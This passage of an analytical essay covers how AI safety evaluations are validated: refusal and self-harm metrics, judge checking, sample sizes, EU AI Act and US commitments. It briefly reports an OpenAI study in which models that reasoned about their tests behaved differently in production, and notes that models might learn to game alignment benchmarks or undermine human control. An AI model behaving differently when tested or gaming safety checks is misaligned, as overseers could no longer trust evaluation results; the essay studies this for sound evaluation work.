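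The problem also occurs in real models. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources, a failure that a refusal rate would not measure.

Anthropic already used metrics like those in the second and third rows when it tested the Claude 4.5 models. It divided its self-harm prompts into clearly risky, harmless and ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of the clearly risky prompts and refused 0.075 per cent of the harmless ones. The older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of the risky prompts and refused none of the harmless ones, so even the better metric could do little to distinguish the models.

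An appropriate response is also harder for a judge to recognise than a refusal. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, recommends splitting a complicated property into separate pass-or-fail questions. For self-harm, the questions might ask whether the model withheld the method, acknowledged the person's distress and named a source of help. Clinicians can then check the judge on each question, and developers can see which part of a response failed.

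The grant guidance also suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns of conversation, and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. If a model fails five out of 100 items, the 95 per cent interval for its failure rate runs from about 2 to 11 per cent. With 50 failures out of 1,000, it runs from about 4 to 7 per cent. The smaller test could reveal serious faults but could not reliably distinguish a 5 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one.

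Developers also have to choose how to score longer conversations. Business Standard describes an example in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own, so Anthropic grades the whole conversation and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. This fits the risk better than grading each reply separately, but it makes the failure rate depend on the conversation's length. If each reply has an independent 2 per cent chance of being inappropriate, the model fails about 10 per cent of five-reply conversations and 33 per cent of twenty-reply ones. Developers who use this rule need to report how long the conversations were.

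### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Other providers of general-purpose models have baseline duties on matters such as technical documentation and copyright, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026).

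The clause on evaluation does not mention validity. A company could reasonably argue that a state-of-the-art test must be valid, but the clause does not specify what evidence would show that a test is valid. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a model has "high impact capabilities", so benchmarks also help determine who has the duty to evaluate. An invalid benchmark could therefore affect which models receive the closest scrutiny.

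The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. The European Commission published the Code's safety and security chapter on 10 July 2025, according to the references in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) summarises the Code as requiring evaluations to target specific systemic risks, show high scientific and technical rigour, and match the context in which people will use the model. The last requirement is close to a demand for validity evidence. For example, a test of single questions would poorly match a model that people will use mainly as an agent.

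The Code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that following it helps companies show that they meet the Act's corresponding requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticizes the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. The Act's evaluation duty falls on providers, so it does not apply to an academic who reports a HarmBench score but has no model on the market.

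In the United States, developers' main commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these evaluators have no uniform set of rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance on evaluating AI, but it is not a regulator, so its guidance does not by itself bind developers.

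Some official guidance concentrates on disclosure. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, whose members include the EU AI Office's safety unit and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. Disclosure lets outsiders look for faults, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test the measure. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies publish results on dangerous capabilities but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

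### Whether checklists change practice

No published study seems to have examined whether any of these checklists has changed how researchers choose or validate safety measures. Bean and colleagues published their checklist only in 2025, so many of the papers it might influence have yet to appear.

They recommend that authors print the completed checklist in an appendix and explain why they skipped any item, which would make any effect of the checklist easier to detect. Reviewers could then compare papers that include it with similar papers that don't, although careful authors may be more likely to include it. A conference that required the checklist in some randomly chosen subject areas would provide better evidence.

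Anthropic's practice is weak evidence that its November recommendations had any effect, because the company was already scoring both harmful answers and needless refusals at least as early as Opus 4.5. Its September 2026 test of influence operations used 16 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one item, that is well short of the 100 distinct items Anthropic suggests to grant applicants. That suggestion concerns wellbeing tests, but the comparison shows that even a company with ample resources does not always build tests that large.

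### Cost, speed and fixed standards

Validation takes time and money that small research groups may not have. Yu and colleagues label the items in their checklist as low, medium or high effort, and concede that adoption will depend on resources, which could worsen inequalities among researchers. Some of the work takes little effort, such as writing a definition or listing the risks that a benchmark leaves out. A person who spends two minutes on each of 200 answers can check a judge in under seven hours, though hiring clinicians or weapons experts to do it would cost far more. Bean and colleagues say that a small, well-sampled set of items can be more valid than a large one and cost less to run.

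The objection that validation is too expensive is also weaker for popular benchmarks, because one team's validation can help everyone who uses the benchmark for the same purpose. The objection is stronger for a specialised test that only one paper will use, and making a narrower claim may then be better than running a validation study.

The speed at which models change is the harder problem. OpenAI writes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, so developers must keep checking whether results still apply in real use. A validation study can therefore be out of date by the time it is published, although parts of it may remain valid. For example, the check of TruthfulQA's reference answers mostly still holds.

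Comparisons between models may also stay valid for longer than failure rates. In the OpenAI study of models that reasoned about their tests, they behaved differently in production than in the tests, but those that scored better still tended to behave better in production. This is some reason to keep using the tests for comparisons after their failure rates have become unreliable. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping exact records of models, prompts and judges, which let later researchers work out which evidence still applies.

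Fixed standards could also preserve bad measures. If a regulator had required TruthfulQA in 2022, for example, companies might still be reporting it. The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* called the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature". More recently, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

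A regulator can avoid much of this danger by specifying the kind of evidence it requires and letting companies choose the benchmark. For instance, it could ask a company to show that its refusal measure detects a model with weakened safety training, without requiring HarmBench. The Act's wording could support either approach, since "standardised protocols" suggests fixed tests and "the state of the art" suggests replacing them. Even an open rule would give older benchmarks some advantage, because researchers have had more time to gather evidence about them.

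Requiring full validation could also discourage exploratory work. Yu and colleagues value open-ended methods because these methods find risks that fixed tests miss. A researcher needs only one confirmed case to show that a new kind of failure can happen, but a company that says a model is safe enough to release needs much more evidence, because it is claiming that serious failures are rare.

The EU Code calls for more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Code also allows a company to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. The standard of evidence should depend on the claim being made, since a rough test that a researcher built to look for problems can later appear in a system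 card as evidence that there are none.
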